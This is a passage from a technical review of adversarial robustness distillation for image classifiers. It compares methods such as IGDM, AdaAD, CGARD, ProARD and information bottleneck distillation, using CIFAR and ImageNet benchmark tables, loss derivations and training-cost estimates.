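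CARD builds on AdaAD, with or without IGDM. It uses the finished student to fine-tune the teacher, then continues training the student with the new teacher. This raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 trained with IGDM from 28.17% to 29.00%, almost level with the original teacher. Part of such gains comes from longer training. CARD added 0.85 points for a MobileNetV2 trained with AdaAD alone, but Li and colleagues gained 0.60 points by continuing with the unchanged teacher.

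### Gradient distance and cosine similarity

Lee and colleagues tested whether IGDM aligns the student's input gradients with the teacher's by measuring the Euclidean distance and cosine similarity between them, each averaged over the test images. For ARD students of the BDM-AT teacher, IGDM reduced the distance, as reported earlier, and raised the cosine similarity from 0.439 to 0.571. For AdaAD students, it reduced the distance from 0.107 to 0.086 and raised the similarity from 0.567 to 0.643. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised the similarity for ARD students from 0.613 to 0.683.

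Across the ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-100, smaller distances and larger cosines went with higher AutoAttack accuracy. The distance is less reliable than the cosine because a student can reduce it just by having smaller gradients. Among the MobileNetV2 students of the same teacher, TRADES with IGDM and AdaAD with IGDM both had a distance of 0.097, but their robust accuracies were 22.05% and 27.43%. The more robust student had the larger cosine (0.583, compared with 0.469). The cosine doesn't fully predict robustness either, since RSLAD and AdaAD without IGDM had almost equal cosines (0.490 and 0.497) but differed by 2.4 points in robust accuracy.

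### Two controls

IGDM might help because its target comes from the teacher, or because any penalty on the student's output differences makes the student smoother. A directly computed gradient might also work just as well. Lee and colleagues tested these possibilities by replacing IGDM with other terms in ARD. All the students below are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 with the BDM-AT teacher.

| Term added to ARD | Weight | Clean | AutoAttack | Gradient distance | Cosine |
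|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.51% | 24.77% | 0.142 | 0.439 |
| Direct gradient matching | 10 | 61.05% | 25.33% | 0.132 | 0.453 |
| Direct gradient matching | 100 | 60.36% | 24.62% | 0.121 | 0.445 |
| Direct gradient matching | 1,000 | 57.08% | 24.14% | 0.108 | 0.445 |
| Direct gradient matching | 10,000 | 43.22% | 19.18% | 0.105 | 0.404 |
| Zero difference | 1 | 57.73% | 25.64% | 0.119 | 0.461 |
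| Zero difference | 10 | 52.21% | 25.98% | 0.118 | 0.464 |
| Zero difference | 30 | 47.61% | 25.05% | 0.119 | 0.439 |
| TRADES penalty | 5 | 58.07% | 26.06% | 0.117 | 0.466 |
| TRADES penalty | 20 | 50.87% | 26.30% | 0.115 | 0.462 |
| IGDM | 100 | 61.62% | 28.79% | 0.101 | 0.571 |

Direct matching compares the derivatives, as KDIGA does. For weights from 1 to 60, robust accuracy stayed between 24.7% and 25.3%. Larger weights reduced both clean and robust accuracy. The distance between the gradients kept shrinking up to a weight of about 3,000, but the cosine between them hardly changed, so the student's gradients were mostly getting smaller without turning towards the teacher's. If the cosine between two gradients is 0.44, changing only the length of the student's gradient can't reduce the distance below about 90% of the length of the teacher's.

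Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. They argue that input gradients are low-level features, like pixels, so matching them is similar to comparing two pictures pixel by pixel. The training recipe may also be responsible. This experiment combined a ReLU network with a non-adaptive optimiser, and the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues worked badly with either. Shao and colleagues gained robustness by adding direct matching to ARD, but they measured it against PGD and started from a much weaker baseline. The control therefore shows that the indirect loss is easier to train in this setting, but not how well direct matching could do with a recipe designed for it.

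The zero-difference control removes the teacher's half of the IGDM loss and trains the student to give the same output at $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. A robust teacher's output barely changes within the box, so the teacher's difference could be replaced with zero. The TRADES penalty is similar but compares the student's outputs at $x+\delta$ and $x$. Both methods only smooth the student's output. At their best, they raised robust accuracy by 1.2 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 4.0 for IGDM, and lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. A lighter TRADES penalty raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4.

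This is better evidence of transfer than any of the experiments with KDIGA or IGAM, which lacked a control without the teacher's gradient. Smoothing accounts for at most about a third of IGDM's gain here. The cosines are consistent with this, since smoothing left them below 0.47. The control also explains why IGDM preserves clean accuracy. A student that must keep its output constant across the box cannot respond to changes that make an image look more or less like its class. The teacher responds to some of those changes, and IGDM lets the student respond the same way.

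### A gradient target or two labels

The IGDM loss uses nothing but the teacher's outputs at two points, so it could also count as a form of label matching. For a squared distance, some algebra makes the relationship exact. Let $e_+$ and $e_-$ be the gaps between the student's and teacher's logits at $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. Then

$$\|e_+\|^2 + \|e_-\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|e_+ - e_-\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|e_+ + e_-\|^2$$

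The left side is the loss for matching logits at both points. The first term on the right is half the IGDM loss. The second term measures the error that the two points share, which for nearly linear networks is the error at the clean image. Matching logits at both points therefore already includes matching gradients along $\delta$. IGDM isolates the gradient-matching part so that training can give it a much larger weight.

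If a student's logits are wrong by the same amount at both points, the errors cancel and its IGDM loss is zero, so IGDM can't teach the student which class is correct. It also misses bends that are symmetric about the image. The curved student from the earlier example, with the margin $2x_1 - 100(x_2 - 0.1)^2$, has a margin of −2.4 at $(0.8, -0.1)$ and −1.6 at $(1.2, 0.3)$. The difference is −0.8, the same as the teacher's. A label on the perturbed image would reveal the error, because the teacher's margin there is 1.6. IGDM therefore depends on the loss it accompanies to correct such errors, as well as for clean accuracy.

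Lee and colleagues tested whether two labels are enough by varying how much weight AdaAD puts on matching the teacher on the perturbed image versus the clean one. As the weight on the perturbed image fell from 1 to 0.25, robust accuracy fell from 27.82% to 25.51% and the cosine from 0.568 to 0.526. They conclude that distilling two points is insufficient to capture the teacher's gradients. But the two weights always summed to 1, so adding a clean label meant weakening the perturbed one. IGDM kept the perturbed label at full strength and added a term with a weight of up to 70. The test shows that redistributing AdaAD's weight doesn't help, but it is little evidence about how two strongly weighted labels would do.

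CGARD is another comparison, since it uses the teacher's labels from two points in the box without taking a difference. Its results and those for IGDM in *CARD* come from the same group, with the same WideResNet-34-10 teachers and identical AdaAD baselines.

| Student | AdaAD | AdaAD with IGDM | CGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 52.02% | 52.65% | 52.46% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 49.95% | 50.34% | 50.86% |
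| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 27.80% | 28.17% | 28.49% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 25.55% | 27.44% | 27.66% |

CGARD is slightly more robust in three of the four settings. Both of its labels contribute, and on CIFAR-10 Li and colleagues measured about 51.8% for ResNet-18 with either one alone. With these teachers, adding a well-chosen second label improves robustness about as much as matching an output difference. Li and colleagues did not test CGARD with a teacher as strong as BDM-AT, the teacher with which IGDM gained most.

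## Changing the architecture or the size of the student

A robust teacher is most useful when it can teach a network unlike itself, such as a small network for a phone or a new architecture that nobody has trained adversarially. How much the two networks can differ depends on the distillation target.

### What the two networks have to share

Matching soft labels requires only that the teacher and student have the same classes. Matching activations requires a layer in each network whose values correspond, which usually means vectors of the same length. Matching input gradients requires the same input space. A ResNet and a vision transformer that both take 224 × 224 colour images each produce a gradient with 150,528 values, despite their different architectures. The gradient of the loss also requires both networks to have an output for the correct class, which is why IGAM gave its teacher a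 new last layer before transferring robustness between datasets.

If these conditions are met, the matching loss can be computed, but the student may still gain no robustness. Shao and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 with soft labels on clean ImageNet images. At a budget of 0.003 (slightly below 1/255), the teacher had 59.4% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD and the student had 1.5%, no better than the 2.0% of a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher. The two networks had the same classes and similar architectures. The true labels had half the weight in the loss and probably contributed to the student's low robustness.

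No published study seems to compare all three targets on the same pairs of architectures. Vaishnavi and colleagues compared activations with labels, and Shao and colleagues compared gradients with labels. These experiments can therefore show whether a target works for a particular pair of architectures, but not which of the three works best.

### An extra layer when the widths differ

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate activations and a ResNet-18 or VGG11 has 512, so their activations cannot be matched directly. Vaishnavi and colleagues insert one fully connected layer after the penultimate layer of the wider network. On CIFAR-10, this layer reduces the ResNet-50's 2,048 values to 512. It stays in the network as the new penultimate layer, so the logits depend on the same values that the student has to match.

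Awais and colleagues match the largest value in each channel. They tried two other conversions for networks with different numbers of channels. Adaptive pooling shortens the longer list of values by combining neighbouring entries, and an affine transformation computes weighted sums of all the entries. Pooling is simpler, but the order of channels in a network is arbitrary, so neighbouring entries may have nothing in common.

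Vaishnavi and colleagues tested the extra layer on larger images with Restricted-ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The teacher was an AlexNet, an early and simple convolutional network, and they reduced its 4,096 penultimate activations to 2,048. The students trained on clean images. The attack was AutoPGD with a Euclidean budget of 3.0.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoPGD |
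|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (the teacher) | adversarial | 87.67% | 75.24% |
| ResNet-50 | activations | 88.19% | 67.90% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 95.47% | 84.36% |
| VGG16 | activations | 87.86% | 73.30% |
| VGG16 | adversarial | 92.40% | 80.91% |

Both students gained a good deal of robustness, but the ResNet-50 ended up 16 points less robust than adversarial training can make it. Both had almost the same clean accuracy as the AlexNet teacher, although their architectures can do much better. A weak teacher therefore seems to limit a stronger student. The VGG16 kept more of the teacher's robustness than the ResNet-50, perhaps because its plain stack of layers is closer to AlexNet's design.

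### Small students of large teachers

Activation matching worked much worse in the other direction. Vaishnavi and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to teach several networks on CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean perturbation budget of 1.0.

| Student | Activations, clean images | Adversarial training, no teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.54% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-18 | 40.56% | 48.99% |
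| VGG19 | 28.03% | 45.52% |
| VGG11 | 23.74% | 46.08% |

Swapping the teacher and student can make a large difference. With the VGG11 as teacher, the ResNet-50 reached 47.24% robust accuracy, about twice what the VGG11 reached with the ResNet-50 as teacher. On Restricted-ImageNet, an AlexNet taught by a ResNet-50 also fell short, with 51.72% robust accuracy compared with 75.24% after adversarial training.

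Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that simple students cannot learn the robust features of a complex teacher. They rank complexity by the time one epoch of training takes, which is a rough measure of what a network can represent. Ranking by number of parameters would give a different order, since a VGG19 has more parameters than a ResNet-18. The ResNets may also have done better because they share the teacher's design. But a small network can be more robust than this distillation makes it, because adversarial training made the VGG11 almost as robust as the ResNet-50. The shortfall probably arises because a student that lacks the capacity to compute the teacher's features learns other features that correlate with them on clean images. Training on clean images does not penalise the student when these substitutes fail under attack.

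### Convolutional networks and transformers

The inner layers of a convolutional network and a vision transformer differ in more than width, so adding a layer that corrects the width does not make them comparable. A convolutional network processes an image in stages, with more channels and a coarser grid at each stage. In a ResNet-50, the grid shrinks from 56 × 56 positions with 256 channels to 7 × 7 positions with 2,048. A small vision transformer such as ViT-S/16 cuts the image into 196 square patches and keeps one vector of 384 numbers for each patch at every layer, so none of its layers corresponds to a particular stage of the ResNet. It also has a class token, an extra vector that collects information for the final decision.

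The values also mean different things in the two architectures. Early convolutional layers respond to a few neighbouring pixels, whereas a transformer's first layer can combine patches from opposite corners of the image. In a network with ReLU, a channel's largest value shows how strongly a pattern appears, and zero means it is absent. A transformer's vectors also contain large negative values, which a maximum would ignore. MixACM's loss could still be computed between a convolutional network and a transformer, but it would compare quantities with different roles.

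*Heterogeneous Complementary Distillation* (2025) attributes the frequent failure of both feature and logit matching between convolutional networks and transformers to differences in their representations. *Heterogeneous Asymmetric Contrastive Distillation* (2026) measured these differences with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether the same pairs of images have similar representations in both networks and so does not need layers of equal width. Representations were much more consistent between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a transformer.

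Soft labels also depend on architecture. In the same measurements, the transformer teacher's probabilities were much more concentrated on one class than the convolutional teacher's, even after the logits were rescaled to remove differences in size. These experiments concern ordinary accuracy, and adversarially trained transformers may behave differently. But if they are also more confident, they could be poor teachers for the same reasons as confident convolutional teachers.

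One way to avoid the mismatch is to transfer the similarities between images instead of the activations. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) used a loss based on CKA to align a student with the class token of a large transformer trained only on ImageNet. The student resisted every attack in the comparison better than one trained with a competing method, DMDistill. Its clean accuracy was lower than that of a student trained with the paper's own method, which takes features from a diffusion model. The paper describes feature distillation between transformers and convolutional networks as an open problem.

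### Input gradients between a ResNet and a transformer

Matching input gradients doesn't require pairing the teacher's layers with the student's, and Shao and colleagues used KDIGA on ImageNet to distill from convolutional networks to transformers and the reverse. For the transformer student, they fine-tuned a normally trained ViT-S/16 with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as teacher. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on 1,000 test images, with perturbation budgets as fractions of the pixel range.

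| Network | Clean | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the teacher) | 63.1% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-18 student | 54.2% | 45.9% | 31.9% | 19.1% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S/16 before distillation | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-S/16 student | 77.7% | 65.3% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 1.1% |

At a budget of 0.003, distillation raised the transformer's robust accuracy from 6.0% to 32.6% without lowering its clean accuracy. Shao and colleagues overstate this gain in their discussion by giving the transformer's starting point as 0.4%, the figure for an ordinary ResNet-18. When the budget grew to 0.01, the transformer's robust accuracy was only 1.1%, lower than the ResNet-18 student's.

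Some entries in the table may be unreliable. The transformer student's 65.3% at 0.001 is identical to its accuracy against PGD, although AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by nearly 18 points at 0.003, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The teacher's 47.5% at 0.001 is also surprisingly low, since a perturbation of that size is a quarter of one brightness level and the teacher was trained to resist perturbations 16 times as large.

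Besides ViT-S/16, Shao and colleagues distilled three other ordinarily trained transformers into a ResNet-18. DeiT-S/16 has the same design as ViT-S/16 but a different training recipe, and ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 are larger.

| Teacher | Teacher, 0.003 | Student, clean | Student, 0.003 | Student, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 6.0% | 60.0% | 25.0% | 0.7% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 0.0% | 63.6% | 23.7% | 0.1% |
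| ViT-B/16 | 5.4% | 64.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 8.5% | 65.9% | 19.1% | 0.0% |

Every student was more robust than its teacher at a perturbation budget of 0.003. Shao and colleagues present this as robustness transferring between architectures, but smoothing explains it better, especially for the DeiT, which had no measured robustness at this budget. Students that kept less clean accuracy were more robust, and the student of the robust ResNet-50 had the lowest clean accuracy (54.2%) and the highest robust accuracy (31.9%). The ViT-S/16 student doesn't fit this trend, because it gained robustness without losing clean accuracy. It was also the only student that started from a trained network, and Shao and colleagues did not fine-tune a transformer with a gradient penalty alone, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from the teacher.

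A larger student helped only a little. Against PGD with a budget of 0.003, a ResNet-18 distilled from the robust ResNet-50 reached 37.5% accuracy, a ResNet-34 reached 42.7% and a ResNet-101 reached 44.7%. A ResNet-50 student, which has the teacher's architecture, reached 12.4% at a budget of 0.01, compared with 49.0% for the teacher. Differences in size or design therefore don't explain most of the loss at larger budgets. The likely cause is that gradients were matched only at clean images, which lets the student's gradients change elsewhere in the perturbation box.

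### How many images a student can learn robustly

When the student trains on perturbed images, its size affects which of them it can learn. Lee and Chung repeated their search for robustly unlearnable images with four architectures. An image is robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks of one architecture misclassify it under attack. The table gives the number of such images among the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. The last two columns each cover a single training method and give the number of images that all ten networks trained with that method misclassify under attack.

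| Student | All six methods | Plain adversarial training | ARD, Chen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

The unlearnable set shrinks from 18% of the training images for MobileNetV2 to 3% for WideResNet-34-10. The figure of 1,559 also appears in Lee and Chung's CIFAR-100 results, so one of the two entries may be a copying error, but WideResNet-28-10 shows the same trend on both datasets.

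Lee and Chung interpret the trend as a limit on what small networks can represent, but the last column complicates this. With the Chen teacher, the number hardly falls as the student grows, and a WideResNet-34-10 fails on almost four times as many training images as it does with plain adversarial training. A large network evidently can fit these images, but labels from an uncertain teacher do not make it do so. Part of the decline in the first column may therefore reflect a greater ability to fit the training set, which does not always help on new images.

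According to their theory, a confident teacher should harm a smaller student more, because the smaller student cannot learn as many of the images. The evidence for this is mixed. Lee and colleagues replaced the Chen teacher with the more robust Cui teacher on CIFAR-10. MobileNetV2 then lost more robustness than ResNet-18 when distilled with AdaAD, but not when distilled with ARD or RSLAD.

### Many student sizes from one network

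Developers who need a robust model for many different devices would normally have to distill a student for each. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, train one large network that contains the students as parts of itself. A student uses only some of the network's layers and channels, and shares their weights with the whole. In the version based on ResNet, each of five stages can have one of three depths, and each layer one of three widths and one of three expansions (the number of channels in the middle of a block). This gives

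$$\left(9^2 + 9^3 + 9^4\right)^5 \approx 2 \times 10^{19}$$

possible students. Training proceeds in four steps:

1. Train the complete network with TRADES. It then serves as the teacher.
2. Sample students that differ from it only in width, and train them with RSLAD's soft-label loss.
3. Sample students that differ in width and depth.
4. Sample students that differ in width, depth and expansion.

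When Mousavi and colleagues sampled students of all sizes from the start, even the most accurate one was about 13 points less accurate than a separately trained ResNet-50. The gradual order raised the best clean accuracy among 1,000 sampled students by 13 points and the best robust accuracy by 14. For a version based on MobileNet, the gains were 10 and 5 points. This may be because updates for very small students disturb the shared weights before the larger students have learned from the teacher.

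For a given device, an evolutionary search looks for the student with the best combination of clean and robust accuracy within a limit on computation. A small network predicts both accuracies, with a typical error of 0.7 to 0.8 points, so the search does not have to attack every candidate. The next table compares the selected students with students trained separately using RSLAD and a WideResNet-34-10 teacher. Robust accuracy is measured against 20-step PGD at 8/255.

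| Student and dataset | RSLAD, clean | ProARD, clean | RSLAD, PGD | ProARD, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 87.0% | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| MobileNetV3, CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 80.6% | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 55.3% | 60.1% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| MobileNetV3, CIFAR-100 | 54.9% | 55.3% | 28.7% | 27.8% |

The selected students were about as robust as the separately trained ones, although they had 6% to 25% more parameters for the same amount of computation. For 50 devices, the method cut the total amount of training by a factor of 60. Mousavi and colleagues did not run AutoAttack and used only soft labels. Shared weights would suit activation matching, because a student's channels are a subset of its teacher's and need no conversion.

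### Combining teachers with different architectures

A student can also learn from a convolutional network and a transformer at once. In *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers*, Deng, Palmer and colleagues (2024) gave a ResNet-18 student a separate set of class scores for each teacher. Each set learns to match its teacher's soft labels, on clean images half the time and perturbed images the other half, while the student's final output learns from the true labels. For each image, the teacher with the lower cross-entropy gets more weight, so two teachers with cross-entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

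Deng and colleagues tested the idea that an image perturbed to fool a convolutional network often fails to fool a transformer, so a teacher of each type can correct the other's errors. They used adversarially trained WideResNets and vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-100.

| Teachers | Clean | AutoPGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two WideResNets | 63.6% | 20.1% | 22.4% |
| Two ViTs | 63.8% | 21.0% | 23.0% |
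| One of each | 65.4% | 22.9% | 23.3% |
| Two of each | 67.1% | 24.3% | 24.5% |

The ResNet-18 did at least as well with two transformer teachers as with two convolutional ones, so soft labels on a mixture of clean and perturbed images can work even when the teachers and student have different architectures. It did better still with one teacher of each kind, but the gain over two transformers was 1.9 points against AutoPGD and only 0.3 against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

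The teachers' fit to the training data may matter as much as their architecture. In another experiment, two adversarially trained ResNet-164s with over 99% training accuracy produced a student barely better than one taught by two transformers with no adversarial training. Deng and colleagues suspected overfitting and afterwards chose teachers with 75% to 90% training accuracy. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* found no consistent trend in student robustness when it sorted its 15 teachers by architecture.

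Mixed teachers also did not produce the most robust student. Against AutoPGD, the student taught by a WideResNet and a transformer had 24.70% accuracy, while one trained by RSLAD with the WideResNet alone had 30.52%. The mixed-teacher student had higher clean accuracy, at 66.98% compared with 57.91%. It also used random dropout at test time, which can weaken gradient attacks and so make a student look more robust than it is.

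For vision-language models, *MMT-ARD* (2025) distills two teachers into one student and reports gains with both transformer and ResNet image encoders. The gains are clearest against weak attacks, while against strong attacks the method is only competitive with other methods.

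## Clean accuracy, robustness and training cost

Many of the students described so far gained robustness but lost clean accuracy, or the reverse. This tradeoff depends largely on the weights in the distillation loss. A better target can sometimes improve one without reducing the other. The choice of target also affects how much computation training needs.

### Why the two accuracies pull apart

Part of the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness comes from the data. Suppose each image has two features that predict its class. Feature A is right on 90% of images, and the attacker can't change it. Feature B is right on 99%, but the attacker can set it to any value. A classifier that uses only B has 99% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that uses only A has 90% of both. A classifier that uses B on half the images and A on the other half has 94.5% clean accuracy and 45% robust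 accuracy. To resist every attack, a classifier has to ignore B, which lowers its clean accuracy by nine percentage points.

Loss terms computed on clean images pull the student towards features like B, while those computed on perturbed images pull it towards features like A.

Real networks rarely reach the best trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that the data allow. For example, the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues beats every student described so far on both. A change in the loss can therefore either improve a student's trade-off or raise one accuracy while lowering the other.

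### Two sweeps of a loss weight

Two experiments on CIFAR-100 each varied one weight. Chan and colleagues changed the weight of IGAM's discriminator, which trains the student's input gradients to resemble the teacher's. Lee and colleagues changed the share of AdaAD's loss that falls on the perturbed image rather than the clean one.

| Method | Weight | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
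| IGAM | 0 | 78.4% | 3.9% | 20-step PGD |
| IGAM | 0.5 | 77.4% | 4.3% | 20-step PGD |
| IGAM | 1 | 74.3% | 7.4% | 20-step PGD |
| IGAM | 2 | 62.4% | 21.7% | 20-step PGD |
| AdaAD | 0.25 | 66.48% | 25.51% | AutoAttack |
| AdaAD | 0.5 | 65.44% | 27.24% | AutoAttack |
| AdaAD | 0.75 | 64.98% | 27.42% | AutoAttack |
| AdaAD | 1 | 64.43% | 27.82% | AutoAttack |

Over its full range, each weight adds about 1.1 points of robust accuracy for every point of clean accuracy lost. The rates aren't comparable, however, because the students and teachers differ and AutoAttack is a much stronger attack than 20 steps of PGD. IGAM's students train only on clean images, and a related method lost almost all its robustness under AutoAttack, so IGAM's real gain is probably smaller.

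Raising AdaAD's weight from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 1.7 points of robustness, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.6. Both increases lower clean accuracy by the same amount. With IGAM, by contrast, most of the change in clean and robust accuracy occurs between weights of 1 and 2, the largest weight tested.

IGAM's other gradient term is the squared distance between the two input gradients. Without the discriminator it has almost no effect, as the first row shows when compared with an ordinarily trained network's 78.7% clean and 0% robust accuracy. With the discriminator at a weight of 2, raising the distance term's weight from 0 to 5 increased both clean accuracy, from 58.9% to 62.9%, and robust accuracy, from 16.0% to 21.7%. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, adding IGDM to AdaAD also raised robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

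### Soft labels and activations together

In 2023, Kuang, Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, combined two of the three targets in one loss. The information bottleneck is a principle for learning activations $Z$ that keep what predicts the class $Y$ and discard everything else about the input $X$:

$$\max \; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

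$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to compute for a deep network, so Kuang and colleagues replace both terms with quantities from a robust teacher. Cross-entropy with the teacher's soft labels stands in for the first term. For the second, they treat the activations of both networks as the centres of Gaussian distributions with equal variance. The KL divergence between two such distributions is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, so the term becomes ordinary activation matching. The complete loss is

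$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\left(S(x),T(x)\right) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\left(S(x'),T(x)\right) + \beta \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\left\|h_i^T(x') - h_j^S(x')\right\|^2$$

Here $h_i^T$ and $h_j^S$ are activations from layer $i$ of the teacher and layer $j$ of the student, averaged over channels, and $a_{ij}$ is a learned weight for that pair of layers. Kuang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and $\beta$ to 0.8.

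Their ablations on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-18 student and a WideResNet-34-10 teacher with 53.08% AutoAttack accuracy.

| Labels | Activations matched | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | learned pairs of layers | 85.25% | 48.35% |
| Smoothed true labels | learned pairs of layers | 85.43% | 48.71% |
| Soft, non-robust teacher | learned pairs of layers | 86.38% | 43.79% |
| Soft, robust teacher | none | 83.37% | 51.48% |
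| Soft, robust teacher | layers at the same level | 83.10% | 51.61% |
| Soft, robust teacher | learned pairs of layers | 83.17% | 52.11% |

Replacing true labels with robust soft labels raises robustness by 3.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. Matching activations raises robustness by only 0.6 points but lowers clean accuracy by 0.2, so it gains more robustness per point of clean accuracy lost. Labels from a non-robust teacher give the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robustness.

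All these students trained on perturbed images. When trained without perturbed images, the method reached 25.49% accuracy against AutoAttack, about half its accuracy with them, while other information bottleneck methods trained the same way scored zero.

### A clean teacher beside a robust one

To make up for a robust teacher's lower clean accuracy, two-teacher methods add an ordinarily trained teacher for the clean images. Multi-teacher adversarial robustness distillation (MTARD) introduced this arrangement, and *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) developed it into B-MTARD. With $T_c$ for the clean teacher and $T_r$ for the robust one, the loss is

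$$\mathcal{L} = w_c\,\mathrm{CE}\left(S(x),T_c(x)\right) + w_r\,\mathrm{CE}\left(S(x'),T_r(x')\right)$$

Training gradually changes $w_c$ and $w_r$ so that the student learns from both teachers at a similar pace. Each teacher also has its own softmax temperature, which rises by 0.001 if the teacher's output has lower entropy than the student's on the same image and falls otherwise. This stops a very confident teacher from dominating.

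*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, from July 2026, adds a clean teacher to the method of Kuang and colleagues. Double distillation uses only that teacher's soft labels, while joint distillation also matches its activations. The next table compares these approaches.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
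|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.40% | 51.47% | 47.76% | 56.21% | 25.48% |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 54.69% | 51.49% | 58.05% | 28.39% |
| Information bottleneck distillation | 83.62% | 54.69% | 51.78% | 58.28% | 29.04% |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 54.71% | 51.69% | 59.09% | 28.26% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 54.77% | 51.89% | 59.45% | 28.79% |
| B-MTARD | 89.52% | 50.91% | 45.12% | 65.25% | 23.06% |

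B-MTARD has by far the highest clean accuracy, but it is less robust under AutoAttack than plain adversarial training. Its paper reports that it outperforms existing methods, and the choice of attack may explain part of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD has a higher average of clean and PGD accuracy than joint distillation (70.2% against 69.4%), but a lower average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy (67.3% against 68.0%).

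Which student is better depends on how often attacks happen. Vaishnavi and colleagues expect attacks to be rare in practice, like credit card fraud, and argue that companies won't accept a large loss of clean accuracy in commercial systems. On CIFAR-10, the B-MTARD student would classify more images correctly than the joint distillation student unless attackers perturbed at least 45% of them. But average accuracy is a poor guide if a single successful attack can do serious damage.

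Joint distillation, which adds a clean teacher, raises clean accuracy by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, and the differences in robustness are too small to interpret. Most of the differences between methods are smaller than the gap between the two scores reported for information bottleneck distillation, 52.11% in the original paper and 51.78% in the joint distillation paper. Joint distillation also has the robust teacher label the perturbed images, whereas the single-teacher method takes all its labels from clean images, so the clean teacher may not account for all of the gain.

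Larger students benefited more from the clean teacher. For a student with 21 million parameters, joint distillation gave 1.2 points more clean accuracy than the single-teacher method and 0.2 points less robustness. For a student with one million, both differences were 0.7 points. Adding B-MTARD's automatic balancing to joint distillation raised clean accuracy to 86.77% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 47.14%, so the balancing seems to favour clean images.

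### Passes through each network

Most differences in training compute come from the number of forward and backward passes. The counts below are per batch and assume ten PGD steps whenever a method searches for perturbations.

| Training | Passes through the student | Passes through the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 |
| Soft labels or activations, clean images | 2 | 1 |
| Input gradients, clean images | 5 | 2 |
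| Adversarial training | 22 | 0 |
| ARD without true labels in the outer loss | 22 | 1 |
| RSLAD | 24 | 1 |
| AdaAD | 22 | 21 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 24 | 22 |
| The same, without the teacher in the inner maximisation | 24 | 2 |

The inner maximisation takes more compute than any of the targets. Among methods that use only clean images, matching gradients takes the most compute, but it still needs far fewer passes than adversarial training. AdaAD is notable for its 21 passes through the teacher, which is usually the larger network.

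### Measured times

Lee and colleagues timed AdaAD and IGDM on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 student and the BDM-AT teacher.

| Method | Teacher in the inner maximisation | Minutes per epoch | Memory (MB) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaAD | yes | 10.62 | 4,711 | 28.06% |
| AdaAD | no | 2.26 | 2,063 | 25.62% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | yes | 11.21 | 4,711 | 30.32% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | no | 3.36 | 2,611 | 29.34% |

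Removing 20 passes through the teacher shortens each AdaAD epoch by more than eight minutes. By this measure, one pass through the teacher takes about as long as five through the student. IGDM without the teacher in the inner maximisation is more robust than the original AdaAD and takes less than a third of the time. These times don't include training the teacher, which was a public network.

Chan and colleagues measured 347 seconds per epoch for IGAM and 815 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, a ratio of 0.43. This is close to the 0.44 expected if the teacher and student are the same size, since IGAM then needs seven passes and adversarial training needs 16. The 347 seconds include a share of the time for training the teacher's new last layer, but not the teacher's original adversarial training.

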